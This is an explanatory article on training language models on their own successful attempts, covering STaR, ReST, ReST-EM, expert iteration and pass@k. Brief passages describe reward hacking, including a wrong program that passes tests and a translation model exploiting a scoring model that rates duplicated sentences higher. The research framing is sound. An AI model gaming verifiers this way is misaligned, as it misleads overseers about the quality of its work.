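# Fine-tuning language models on their own successful trajectories and self-written training data

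## What it means to train a model on its own attempts

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training changes and that persist after a conversation ends. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, mostly written by people, and then on a smaller set of chosen examples, a stage called fine-tuning. These examples can come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself. One way to get examples from the model is to have it attempt tasks and keep the attempts that pass a check for success. Fine-tuning on those makes similar attempts more likely. In newer schemes, the model writes study material about something it has just read and sometimes chooses settings for its own training.

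Good worked solutions are expensive for people to write, and many problems have none. A model that could learn from its own attempts would need fewer human-written solutions. The training method determines how many fewer, and what else people would still have to provide.

### Fixed weights and lost experience

A released model's weights normally stay the same until the next version. While working, the model can use whatever is in its context, meaning the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions, but it loses this information when the context ends. This matters most for agents, which are models set up to act over many steps by running code, searching or editing files. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that if an agent sorts out a difficult customer request today, it still starts from nothing when the same request comes in tomorrow.

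There are two places to keep the experience. The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, can save notes to a file and put the relevant ones back into a later context. Or somebody can train the experience into the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve over a series of work assignments, puts both in one line:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

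Here θ stands for the weights, s for what the harness has stored, e for the new experience and U for the update procedure. A simple experiment can distinguish a change in the weights from a change in what the harness has stored. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) asks a trained model about a fact without showing it the fact, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. It compares this model with the untrained model given the fact in its prompt.

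Most agents today rely on the file because, according to Tablan and colleagues, a weight update needs training infrastructure, risks catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on something new), and requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks. They work for a company that makes memory software, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which argues that released models should keep learning in their weights, describes the same problem with evaluation. A released model comes with a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one specific set of weights, so they no longer describe the model if the weights change.

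One exception is the start-up Trajectory, which sells automatic retraining of open models on feedback from use, according to Inc. Russia. Google Research described another in October 2026, a "sleep" phase in which a model moves what it learned in use into its weights, though Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats it as a published design that may or may not reach a product.

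### How training changes the weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. In supervised fine-tuning the examples are prompts x with chosen responses y, and the training program adjusts the weights θ to lower this loss:

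L(θ) = − Σₜ log P_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. For each weight, the program computes which direction would reduce the total loss and moves the weight slightly that way. This only trains the model to imitate the response, which becomes more likely whether or not it is right.

Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computing time. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small set of added weights that engineers train in place of the full model. Training it takes less memory and computing time, and removing it restores the original model. However, the AI company Thinking Machines found in *On-Policy Distillation* that adapters of one common size trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after training on a large dataset.

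To produce text, software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Near zero, the draw almost always lands on the most likely token, while higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on an early OpenAI model for writing programs. With a single try per problem, a temperature of 0.2 worked best for one of their smaller models. When one success in 100 tries was enough, 0.8 worked best because it gave more varied attempts. A model that is to learn from its own successes needs that variety, because repeating the same mistake gives it no successes to learn from.

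In reinforcement learning, the model produces an attempt, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Nobody has to know beforehand what a good response looks like, as long as somebody or something can recognise one. However, the score conveys little information. Thinking Machines compare it to learning chess without a coach, where the result reflects your own play but comes only once per game and doesn't show which moves mattered. Imitating a stronger model is more like watching a grandmaster, where every move is instructive but many occur in positions a beginner will seldom reach.

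On-policy data consists of training examples sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Examples from another source are off-policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a rule for choosing what to do next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many people use "on-policy" more loosely, for output from any recent version of the same model.

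Training on one's own successes borrows from both sides. The examples are on-policy, and the loss is the plain imitation loss above. The mathematics is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. A standard reinforcement-learning update follows the gradient

∇J = E[ r · ∇ log P_θ(y | x) ]

where r is the reward of attempt y and E is the average over attempts. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out, and what remains is the imitation update on the successes. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, an early version of the method for reasoning problems, make this observation about their own procedure. They also note that it holds only approximately, partly because they take many training steps on one batch of attempts. And something does get lost: an attempt with reward 0 has no effect at all, where a fuller reinforcement-learning method would push its probability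 down.

### The loop, and one round of it

The procedure has four steps.

1. Attempt: the current model tries each task, usually several times. The full record of one try, with the model's reasoning, actions and answers and whatever the environment returned, is a trajectory.
2. Check: a verifier decides which trajectories succeeded. It may be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected one), a learned scoring model or a person.
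3. Write the training set: software pairs each task with its surviving trajectories and throws the others away.
4. Update: supervised fine-tuning on that set produces a new version of the model.

One pass through the four steps is a round. This procedure is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard method for training agents. Repeated rounds are a form of expert iteration, in which a procedure stronger than the model alone (here, many samples plus a verifier) produces examples for the model to imitate. For chat models, where a scoring model checks the attempts, Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more attempts per prompt at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. He adds that there is no canonical account of how to use the method or why it works so well.

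Three small tasks from Chen and colleagues show what a round looks like. They wrote the tasks to test models, and training on them would spoil them for that purpose, but they published the chance that a single attempt by their 12-billion-weight model passes each task's tests. The last two columns are calculated from those chances, assuming a team draws 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | Chance that one attempt passes | Expected passes in 20 | Chance of at least one pass |
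|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | 18 | nearly 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers that stand in even positions | 0.17 | 3.4 | 98% |
| Undo a cipher that rotates letters in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.1 | 10% |

In the middle task, positions count from zero, so the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12, from the 5 and the 7. One attempt starts counting at one and fails because it returns 1. Another omits the check for odd numbers and adds up everything in the even positions. It correctly returns 12 here and 9 on [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], but fails the third published example, [30, 13, 24, 321], where it returns 54 instead of 0. Without that example, this wrong program would have gone into the training set as a success. That would be an accidental error that the tests missed. The term "reward hacking" describes training that comes to favour attempts that satisfy the verifier without doing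 what the task's author wanted.

If three attempts survive, the team pairs each with the task description and fine-tunes the model on the pairs, along with some of the 18 correct answers to the easy task. If the update works, the new model solves the middle task more often than 17 times in 100, and the next round starts from that model. The cipher task most likely contributes nothing, because no attempt at it passed.

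The last column of the table is an instance of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. When the true pass rate p is known, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups of attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 20 draws, pass@5 comes to 60%. Putting 3/20 into the simpler formula gives 56%, and on average that shortcut errs low. For self-training the measure has a direct meaning: averaged over a set of tasks, pass@k is the share of them expected to yield any training example when the model gets k tries at each. On the full set of 164 problems, Chen and colleagues' model solved 28.8% with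 one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

Leaving out the check can make the model much worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares GLM-4.6 before training with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on raw trajectories and one on filtered trajectories, with 1,181 queries in each case. The average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on raw trajectories, and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. This is a single comparison on one model, but the large drop is much less likely to be due to chance than the small gain.

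### Successful attempts and self-written material

The loop above trains a model on its own successful attempts, so the only outside information the model receives is the tasks, the verdicts and, for an agent, whatever its environment returned. This suits skills such as solving equations or repairing software, when the model sometimes succeeds but should do so more reliably. It does little to teach facts the model has never encountered. For example, sampling won't produce last week's change to a company's refund policy, except by luck.

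The other family of methods deals with new information or new kinds of task. The model reads a document or a few demonstrations, writes training material about them, and undergoes fine-tuning on what it wrote. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call such text a self-edit when it directs the model's own update. Self-distillation is a close relative: the model produces outputs with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback or a demonstration, and training then teaches it to match those outputs without the extra information. The check changes along with the material. A summary of a document has no unit tests, so one has to ask whether the model answers questions better after training on it, which means running an update before judging the text. (A preprint of November 2026, which The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026)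 describes, does something else again. There a model edits its weights directly, with no training examples.)

### What people still supply

Researchers often describe these methods as working "without human data", but the phrase can mean different things because people can supply input in four places.

- They can supply the tasks: the questions, the software environments, the documents to learn from. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 of their problems by hand.
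- They can supply the verifier, as answer keys, tests, rules or personal judgement. A scoring model counts here too if it learned from people's ratings.
- They can supply seed examples that show the model what an attempt should look like. Zelikman and colleagues used 10 questions with written-out reasoning to start a loop over 9,741 questions that had only answers.
- They can supply the training settings, such as the number of attempts, the temperature, the size of each weight change and the point at which to stop. Zweiger and colleagues let the model choose some of these, from a menu that people had programmed.

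*Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trains a voice agent on its own trajectories, four per scenario, with "no LLM judge and no teacher anywhere in the loop". Its verifier is a set of automatic rules. The agent's answer must agree with the benchmark, and the agent must not speak its private reasoning aloud or talk too long before the final answer. It must also make at least two tool calls on questions that need several steps. These rules still encode a good deal of human opinion about how a voice agent should behave, even though no person or model grades the individual attempts.

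The list also leaves out the model's original training text. Chen and colleagues trained their model on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public GitHub repositories, and any loop built on such a model draws on the work of the programmers who put the code there.

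## Running the basic loop: sample, check, fine-tune, repeat

The loop predates large language models and comes from programs that play board games. These programs can find good moves by searching through possible continuations, but the search is slow. A neural network trained to predict the search's result can choose moves much faster. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used the trained network to guide the search, which made the search stronger, and then trained the network on the stronger search's results. They named the method expert iteration and tested it on the board game Hex.

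Their "apprentice" is a network that looks at a position and gives each possible move a probability. Their "expert" is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays 10,000 simulated games from the position, spends more of them on moves that have done well so far, and ends by picking the move it tried most. A round goes like this:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and a new apprentice trains to predict the results.
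3. The new apprentice goes into the search and steers the simulations towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

Without the third step, progress would end once the apprentice caught up with the search it learned from. The first apprentice roughly matched that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the search used the apprentice network, it won 97% of its games against the plain version. The network roughly halved the search's speed, but the plain search won only 56% of its games when given twice as many simulations.

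Anthony and colleagues found that expert iteration learned stronger play faster and more steadily than REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient method. Their final program, which started with only the rules, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same method with roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

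### From games to formal proofs

A game-playing program can play against itself, so it always has an opponent of about the right strength. A theorem prover has no such opponent, and there is no obvious way to derive an easier theorem from one that is too hard. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) replaced the opponent with a large set of statements of varied difficulty. They worked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check step by step.

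Their language model, which has 774 million weights, reads what remains to be proved and proposes next steps. A search program tries the proposals and follows the most promising branch. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the steps of that proof go into the training set. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the same base model, which has already learned from human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library.

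Over eight rounds on about 25,000 mathlib theorems, the success rate of a single search on held-out theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The model also proved 76.0% of the training theorems, up from 67.8%, and its average proof shrank from 4.8 steps to 4.0. By the end, the model had written more than 90% of its training data.

All of those theorems already had human proofs, so the team also tried the loop on problems that had almost none. They generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty and supplied proofs only for 100 separate easy ones. After training on its own proofs of easier inequalities, the model solved 6 of the 800 at the hardest level, while searching just as often without retraining solved none.

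The gains on competition problems were modest. The team translated 327 textbook and contest exercises into Lean by hand and added them to the training statements. The share of problems the model solved in a single search, on a separate test of 244 competition problems, then rose from 25.9% to 29.6%. The full run used about as much computing as one A100 data-centre chip could do in 2,000 days. The model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

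### STaR, line by line

Zelikman and colleagues, who name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR, wanted a method that would work on questions in ordinary language. The approach of Polu and colleagues needs problems in Lean, a program that can check the proofs, many samples per problem, and a model already trained on mathematics. STaR needs a set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples. Its full version also shows the model the correct answer when it fails, a step called rationalization. Without these hints, the algorithm is short:

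```
M_0 ← M
for n = 1, 2, …, N:
    for every question x_i:  (r_i, a_i) ← M_(n−1)(x_i)
    D_n ← all (x_i, r_i, y_i) for which a_i = y_i
    M_n ← train(M, D_n)
```

M is the original model, in this case GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The first line makes a copy of it to start from.

In the third line, the current model gets a few-shot prompt (a few worked examples followed by the new question) and writes some reasoning r and an answer a. It makes one attempt per question, choosing the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). For example, one question is where John would have to go to eat at a restaurant on top of the Space Needle. The model writes that the answer must be a place with a space needle, and that the Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle, so the answer is Seattle.

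The fourth line is the verifier. It compares the model's answer with the answer key y and keeps the reasoning if they match. No person or program checks the reasoning itself.

The last line fine-tunes the original model M on the surviving examples, and the fine-tuned model generates the attempts for the next round. Only the better attempts carry over between rounds. Zelikman and colleagues restart from M each time to avoid overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new questions. The first round has 40 training steps, each later round has 20% more than the one before, and the loop stops when accuracy no longer rises.

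### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

The reinforcement-learning gradient, from which failed attempts drop out, takes only a few lines to derive. For one question x, let r(y) be 1 if the attempt y ends in the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model's chance of success is a sum over everything it could write:

J(θ) = Σ_y P_θ(y | x) · r(y)

Only P depends on the weights. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P · ∇log P. Substituting this gives

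∇J = Σ_y P_θ(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log P_θ(y | x)

which is an average over the model's own attempts, so one can estimate it by drawing N of them. Each failure has r = 0, which removes its term:

∇J ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇log P_θ(y | x), summed over the successes only

Apart from a constant factor, this is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on the successes moves the weights.

The match is exact only on average, for random attempts from the current model and one very small step. Besides taking many steps on one batch, STaR uses greedy attempts, which aren't random draws, and it updates M although Mₙ₋₁ wrote the attempts. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), building on earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves something weaker that still holds after many steps. Let "old" stand for the model that wrote the attempts, and let u be the new model's probability for an attempt divided by the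 old model's. The success rate of the new model is then the old model's average of u · r. Since u is never less than 1 + log u,

J(new) ≥ J(old) + E_old[ r · (log P_new(y | x) − log P_old(y | x)) ]

If fine-tuning makes the successful attempts more likely on average than under the old model, and there are enough samples to estimate that average, the success rate on the training questions has to go up. This guarantee becomes looser as the new model moves away from the old one, which is a good reason to draw new attempts every round.

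Discarding failures wastes information, but it makes training more stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an objective built only on successes has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. Lowering the probability of failures has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without bound, and doing this on old samples can ruin the model. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, comes close to repeated fine-tuning on filtered data when attempts are graded only as right or wrong. The main difference is that GRPO also gives failures a weight.

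### What the loop achieved without hints

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on two sets of questions. CommonsenseQA has five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and GSM8K has school word problems that take two to eight calculations.

| GPT-J with | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
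| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |

Fine-tuning on the answers alone used every training question. The final STaR models did better, even though they trained on only 69.7% of the questions in CommonsenseQA and 25.0% in GSM8K, because the rest had no correct attempt. Writing out reasoning helped even though the model generated that reasoning itself.

The 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, however, comes from a version that also included the worked examples in the training prompts. Without them, STaR reached 60.9%, barely more than fine-tuning on the answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues also reported the best result of each run, which probably inflates the numbers slightly.

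A third test, adding two numbers of up to five digits, shows how the loop gets from easy tasks to harder ones. At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. Without hints, it stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. The filter should produce this pattern, because a length at which every attempt fails adds nothing to the training set, and the first correct attempts appear once the model has learned most of the procedure on shorter sums. If all the problems had been five-digit sums, the model would probably have learned nothing.

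GPT-2, an older and smaller model, never got started, even on arithmetic. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, worked out how good a model has to be at the beginning. In their simplified setting, it must beat random guessing at every step of the reasoning, or at every step but one. Their smallest example has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out and give the right answer. If the model picks the right option with probability q at each step, the filter keeps a share q² + (1 − q)² of the attempts. A model that fits the kept attempts exactly then has

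q_new = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

q rises from 0.6 to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96 over three rounds, but if it starts at 0.5 it stays there, because the kept attempts contain as many wrong steps as right ones.

These results are old, and 10% on school word problems was a low score, but the loop is still in use. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information and write reports, lists two main ways to build their training sets automatically: copying successful trajectories from a stronger model, and repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own data. *CUA-Master* (2026) uses the loop for agents that operate a computer. Each round adds newly verified trajectories to the old ones and retrains from the same base model. It then switches to reinforcement learning to get past the plateau that fine-tuning reaches. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025)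 propose keeping the whole search that led to a verified solution, so that the model learns how to search as well as how to write down the result.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Comparing a solution with an answer key checks only the final answer, so if a model gets it right by luck, its bad reasoning goes into the training set as a success. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof.

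Unsound reasoning passes the filter more often when the answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 30 of 100 questions with five answer choices, gets all of those right, and guesses on the other 70. One guess in five is correct, so the filter keeps 14 guesses along with the 30 sound answers, and about a third of the kept attempts contain unsound reasoning. With yes-or-no questions, 35 of the guesses would be correct, and more than half of the kept attempts would be unsound. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that such questions produce a lot of poor reasoning and leave filtering it out as an open problem.

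By the same arithmetic, GPT-J's starting accuracy of 36.6% would correspond to sound reasoning on about 21 questions in 100 and lucky guesses on about 16, so more than 40% of the reasoning kept for its first training set could have been bad. This estimate is rough because real attempts don't divide neatly into reasoning and guessing, but Zelikman and colleagues publish plenty of examples of bad reasoning that reached the right answer. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run up to its home. The model notes that squirrels are not small dogs and concludes that the answer is a tree.

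The filter also keeps biased reasoning when it leads to the correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues warn that the loop would amplify any bias that helps solve the dataset, though in the examples they looked at, the model ignored gender where it was irrelevant.

Drawing more varied attempts to get more training examples was counterproductive in STaR, although it helped Chen and colleagues' model solve more programming tasks. Temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 consistently gave worse models than the basic loop, and on arithmetic the written-out working degenerated into nonsense. Zelikman and colleagues' explanation is that extra attempts mostly add right answers with wrong reasoning. In the example above, ten independent guesses at a five-way question have an 89% chance of including the right answer, so about 62 of the 70 guessed questions would contribute bad reasoning, compared with 30 that contribute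 good reasoning. This is less of a problem for programming tasks because a wrong program seldom passes several tests by chance.

Even so, the reasoning in STaR seems to have improved. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The participants were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to human ones, but that comparison means little because the human explanations came from a crowdsourced dataset in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears over 400 times as the reason for an answer.

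The analysis by Chang and colleagues may explain the improvement. Sound attempts always pass the filter and unsound ones only sometimes do, so each round increases the share of sound attempts. In the two-step example that starts at q = 0.6, the unsound share of the kept attempts falls from 31% to 16% and then to 4%. But this requires the model to produce both kinds of attempt at the same problem. If it cannot reason soundly about a problem, it trains only on lucky guesses at that problem.

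Bad reasoning behind right answers is also common in mathematics, where guessing is much harder. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that this may limit self-improvement, because a model can seem to learn correct reasoning when it only learns to produce correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with correct answers. Another language model, Claude, judged the reasoning, so the exact figure is uncertain.

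Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) collected 32 questions on which a weaker model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of 25 for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary questions because of how the questions were selected.

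One remedy is to check the steps as well as the answer. *Beyond Correctness* uses a second model to score each step of the attempts that reached the correct answer, then discards the half with the worst scores. This removed 65.88% of the attempts with flawed steps. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%, so the step scores helped only moderately.

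## Choosing the number of samples, the restart point and the number of rounds

STaR made one attempt per question, restarted from the original model for each round of training, and stopped when accuracy no longer rose. Later researchers varied each of these choices, partly to save computing time. Generating attempts takes a lot of that time, so in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to get more training out of each batch.

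They worked on machine translation. Their verifier is a scoring model that learned from people's ratings of translations, so it gives each attempt a grade instead of a pass or a fail. A round has two parts:

1. In the Grow step, the model writes many translations of every source sentence, at a temperature of 0.8. The scoring model grades them, and they join the original human translations in one dataset.
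2. In the Improve steps, the team fine-tunes the model several times on that dataset. Each time it keeps only the translations above a threshold, which rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and finally 0.99.

The later selections are better but smaller, and a language model quickly overfits a small dataset. Each Improve step therefore starts from the previous model and makes smaller changes to its weights. Only the last model generates translations for the next Grow step.

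The number of translations per sentence depended on the size of the dataset, with 25 for a large Chinese-English collection, 100 for a small German-English one and 1,000 for a set of English web text to be translated into Chinese. The average scores out of 100 on the German-English data were as follows.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
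| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO) | 71.6 |

Adding the model's own translations without filtering raised the score by one point, and filtering them raised it by about six more. A second Grow step added another five. But the scoring model that gave these scores had also selected the training data. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently from the scoring model and rated one Grow step best. The scoring model had weaknesses that the translation model could learn to exploit over more rounds. For example, it sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the sentence appeared twice. The quality of a learned verifier can therefore limit how many rounds are worth running.

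### The expectation-maximization view

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified ReST for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. A rising threshold has no effect on these problems, because every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same attempts. They also left human solutions out of the training data. They call the method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a statistical technique for fitting a model when some data is missing. Here the missing data is the worked solution, since the dataset has only the question and a way to recognise success.

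Take one question x and, as before, write the model's success rate as J(θ) = Σ_y r(y) · P_θ(y | x). Now let q be any probability distribution over successful attempts. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

log J(θ) = log Σ_y q(y) · [ r(y) · P_θ(y | x) / q(y) ] ≥ Σ_y q(y) · log[ r(y) · P_θ(y | x) / q(y) ]

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log success rate, and the method raises it in two alternating steps.

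The expectation step keeps the current weights and looks for the best q. The two sides are equal when the fraction in square brackets is the same for every successful attempt, which requires

q\*(y) = r(y) · P_old(y | x) / J(old)

The ideal distribution to train on, q\*, is the reward times the current model's probability, scaled to add up to 1. If the model solves a question 20% of the time and writes one particular correct solution 6% of the time, that solution has a probability of 30% under q\*. We can sample from q\* without computing it by drawing attempts from the model and throwing away the failures, which is called rejection sampling.

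The maximization step keeps q\* and changes the weights. Only one part of the bound depends on them, Σ_y q\*(y) · log P_θ(y | x), and raising it means making the successful attempts more likely. That is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the attempts that passed. Putting the steps together gives

log J(new) ≥ log J(old) + Σ_y q\*(y) · [ log P_new(y | x) − log P_old(y | x) ]

This is a slightly tighter form of the guarantee in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, with the same limits.

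The derivation also explains why a question the model never solves contributes nothing, since q\* doesn't exist when J(old) is zero. The maximization step fits the weights to q\* but doesn't specify where training should start, so whether to restart or continue is a practical choice. Because q\* adds up to 1 for every question, each solved question should carry the same weight. Training on all successful attempts gives easy questions more weight, because they have far more solutions than hard ones.

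### How many attempts to draw, and how many to keep

Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023. They trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with known answers from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems with unit tests from APPS. In each round the model made 32 attempts at every mathematics problem and 64 at every programming problem, at a temperature of 0.7. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem for the training set.

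The table shows the effect of that cap. It assumes 32 attempts and a set with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems, which the model solves 80%, 20% and 2% of the time.

| Success rate | Expected successes in 32 | Chance of at least one | Share of training set, no cap | Share with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25.6 | nearly 100% | 78% | 59% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 99.9% | 20% | 37% |
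| 2% | 0.64 | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Without a cap on the number of solutions kept per problem, more than three quarters of the training examples would come from problems the model already solves four times out of five. The cap discards about 16 of the 26 solutions to each easy problem and keeps every solution to the hard ones. It doesn't help with the 52% of hard problems for which the model found no correct solution.

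More attempts would help with the harder problems. If the model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. Easy problems have already reached their limit of 10 solutions, so any new examples come from harder ones. However, the software discards most of the extra attempts because they are failures or surplus solutions.

Whether extra attempts are worth the additional computing depends on the task. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of the loop with two and five attempts per problem, using models of 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, the set of school word problems that STaR used, five attempts raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%, but training took more than four times as much computing. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.0% with about 37% more computing. Going beyond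 five attempts made no meaningful difference. These problems are much easier than those in MATH, so few of them would need dozens of attempts before one succeeded.

Some recent projects set a stricter cap than 10. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about weather data, keeps at most two successful trajectories per question, chosen first for fewer execution errors, then for fewer turns, then for shorter length. *ActICL* (2026), which trains agents to learn tasks from examples that include images, also keeps at most two per query. A low cap keeps the set balanced but makes the selection rule matter more. For instance, picking the shortest of many successes trains the model towards brevity as well as correctness.

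### One large round or several

A team with a fixed budget can draw all its attempts from the original model and train once, or spread them over several rounds. Singh and colleagues compared the two on MATH with the largest PaLM 2 model. The model solved 40.3% of the test problems after one round with three times the usual number of solutions per problem, 41% after two ordinary rounds, and 41.9% after three.

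Several rounds help because a better model makes the later attempts. For a problem with a 2% success rate, 96 attempts by the original model have an 86% chance of producing a solution. If a first round of training raised the success rate to 10%, 32 attempts by the new model would have a 97% chance.

The measured difference is only 1.6 points, though, and may be partly due to chance. In a separate test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse model than training on 2,000. Singh and colleagues suspect random variation, but repeating the runs to measure it would have cost too much.

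On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on both the APPS test problems and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks by Chen and colleagues, even though performance on the training problems kept improving with each round. Singh and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH. Further sampling gives the model new solutions, but only to the same 2,342 problems. Someone has to hold out a separate set of problems and stop the loop when performance on them no longer improves. People also have to supply answers or tests for these held-out problems.

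A single round on only 1,000 MATH questions gave a significant improvement. The large PaLM 2 model gained slightly more than a small one, with 6.34 points against 5.94 on MATH and 6.4 against 5.6 on APPS.

### Restarting or continuing

Each round of ReST fine-tunes the latest weights, while each round of ReST-EM fine-tunes the base model again on the new training data. Singh and colleagues tested both on programming problems. The two did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. Restarting limits how far the weights can drift, because the final model is always only one round of fine-tuning away from the base model.

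Koh and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Across all their experiments, continuing from the latest weights instead of restarting raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0% in one version of the loop and from 67.8% to 78.8% in another. It also took less compute, because the model didn't have to relearn the same things each round.

Much of that difference comes from a single dataset. On CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, the standard loop reached 53.4% with restarts and 94.2% without them. On the other five datasets in the main experiment, dropping restarts improved the standard loop by an average of 1.9 points. The second version of the loop, which trains on all the correct attempts in each round, still gained about 6 points from dropping restarts with CLadder excluded.

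The two findings are compatible because the teams measured different things. Koh and colleagues tested each model on new questions from the dataset it had trained on, where continuing helps. Singh and colleagues found the clearest benefit from restarting on a different test. Their restarted PaLM 2 models also showed no major losses on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks. A team that wants a specialist might therefore reasonably continue, while one that wants to keep a general model's other abilities has a reason to restart.

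### The model's solutions against human ones

MATH and APPS both include human-written solutions, so the model's own solutions can be compared with them as training data. Fine-tuning on the model's solutions beat fine-tuning on the human ones by a wide margin, especially with the large model. However, the comparison was uneven because the training data could include up to 10 model solutions per problem but typically only one human solution.

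Singh and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test on the roughly 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. They trained one copy of the model on a single human solution to each question, and another on one randomly chosen correct solution written by the model. The copy trained on the model's solutions still performed better. Training on many solutions per question over several rounds improved the result further.

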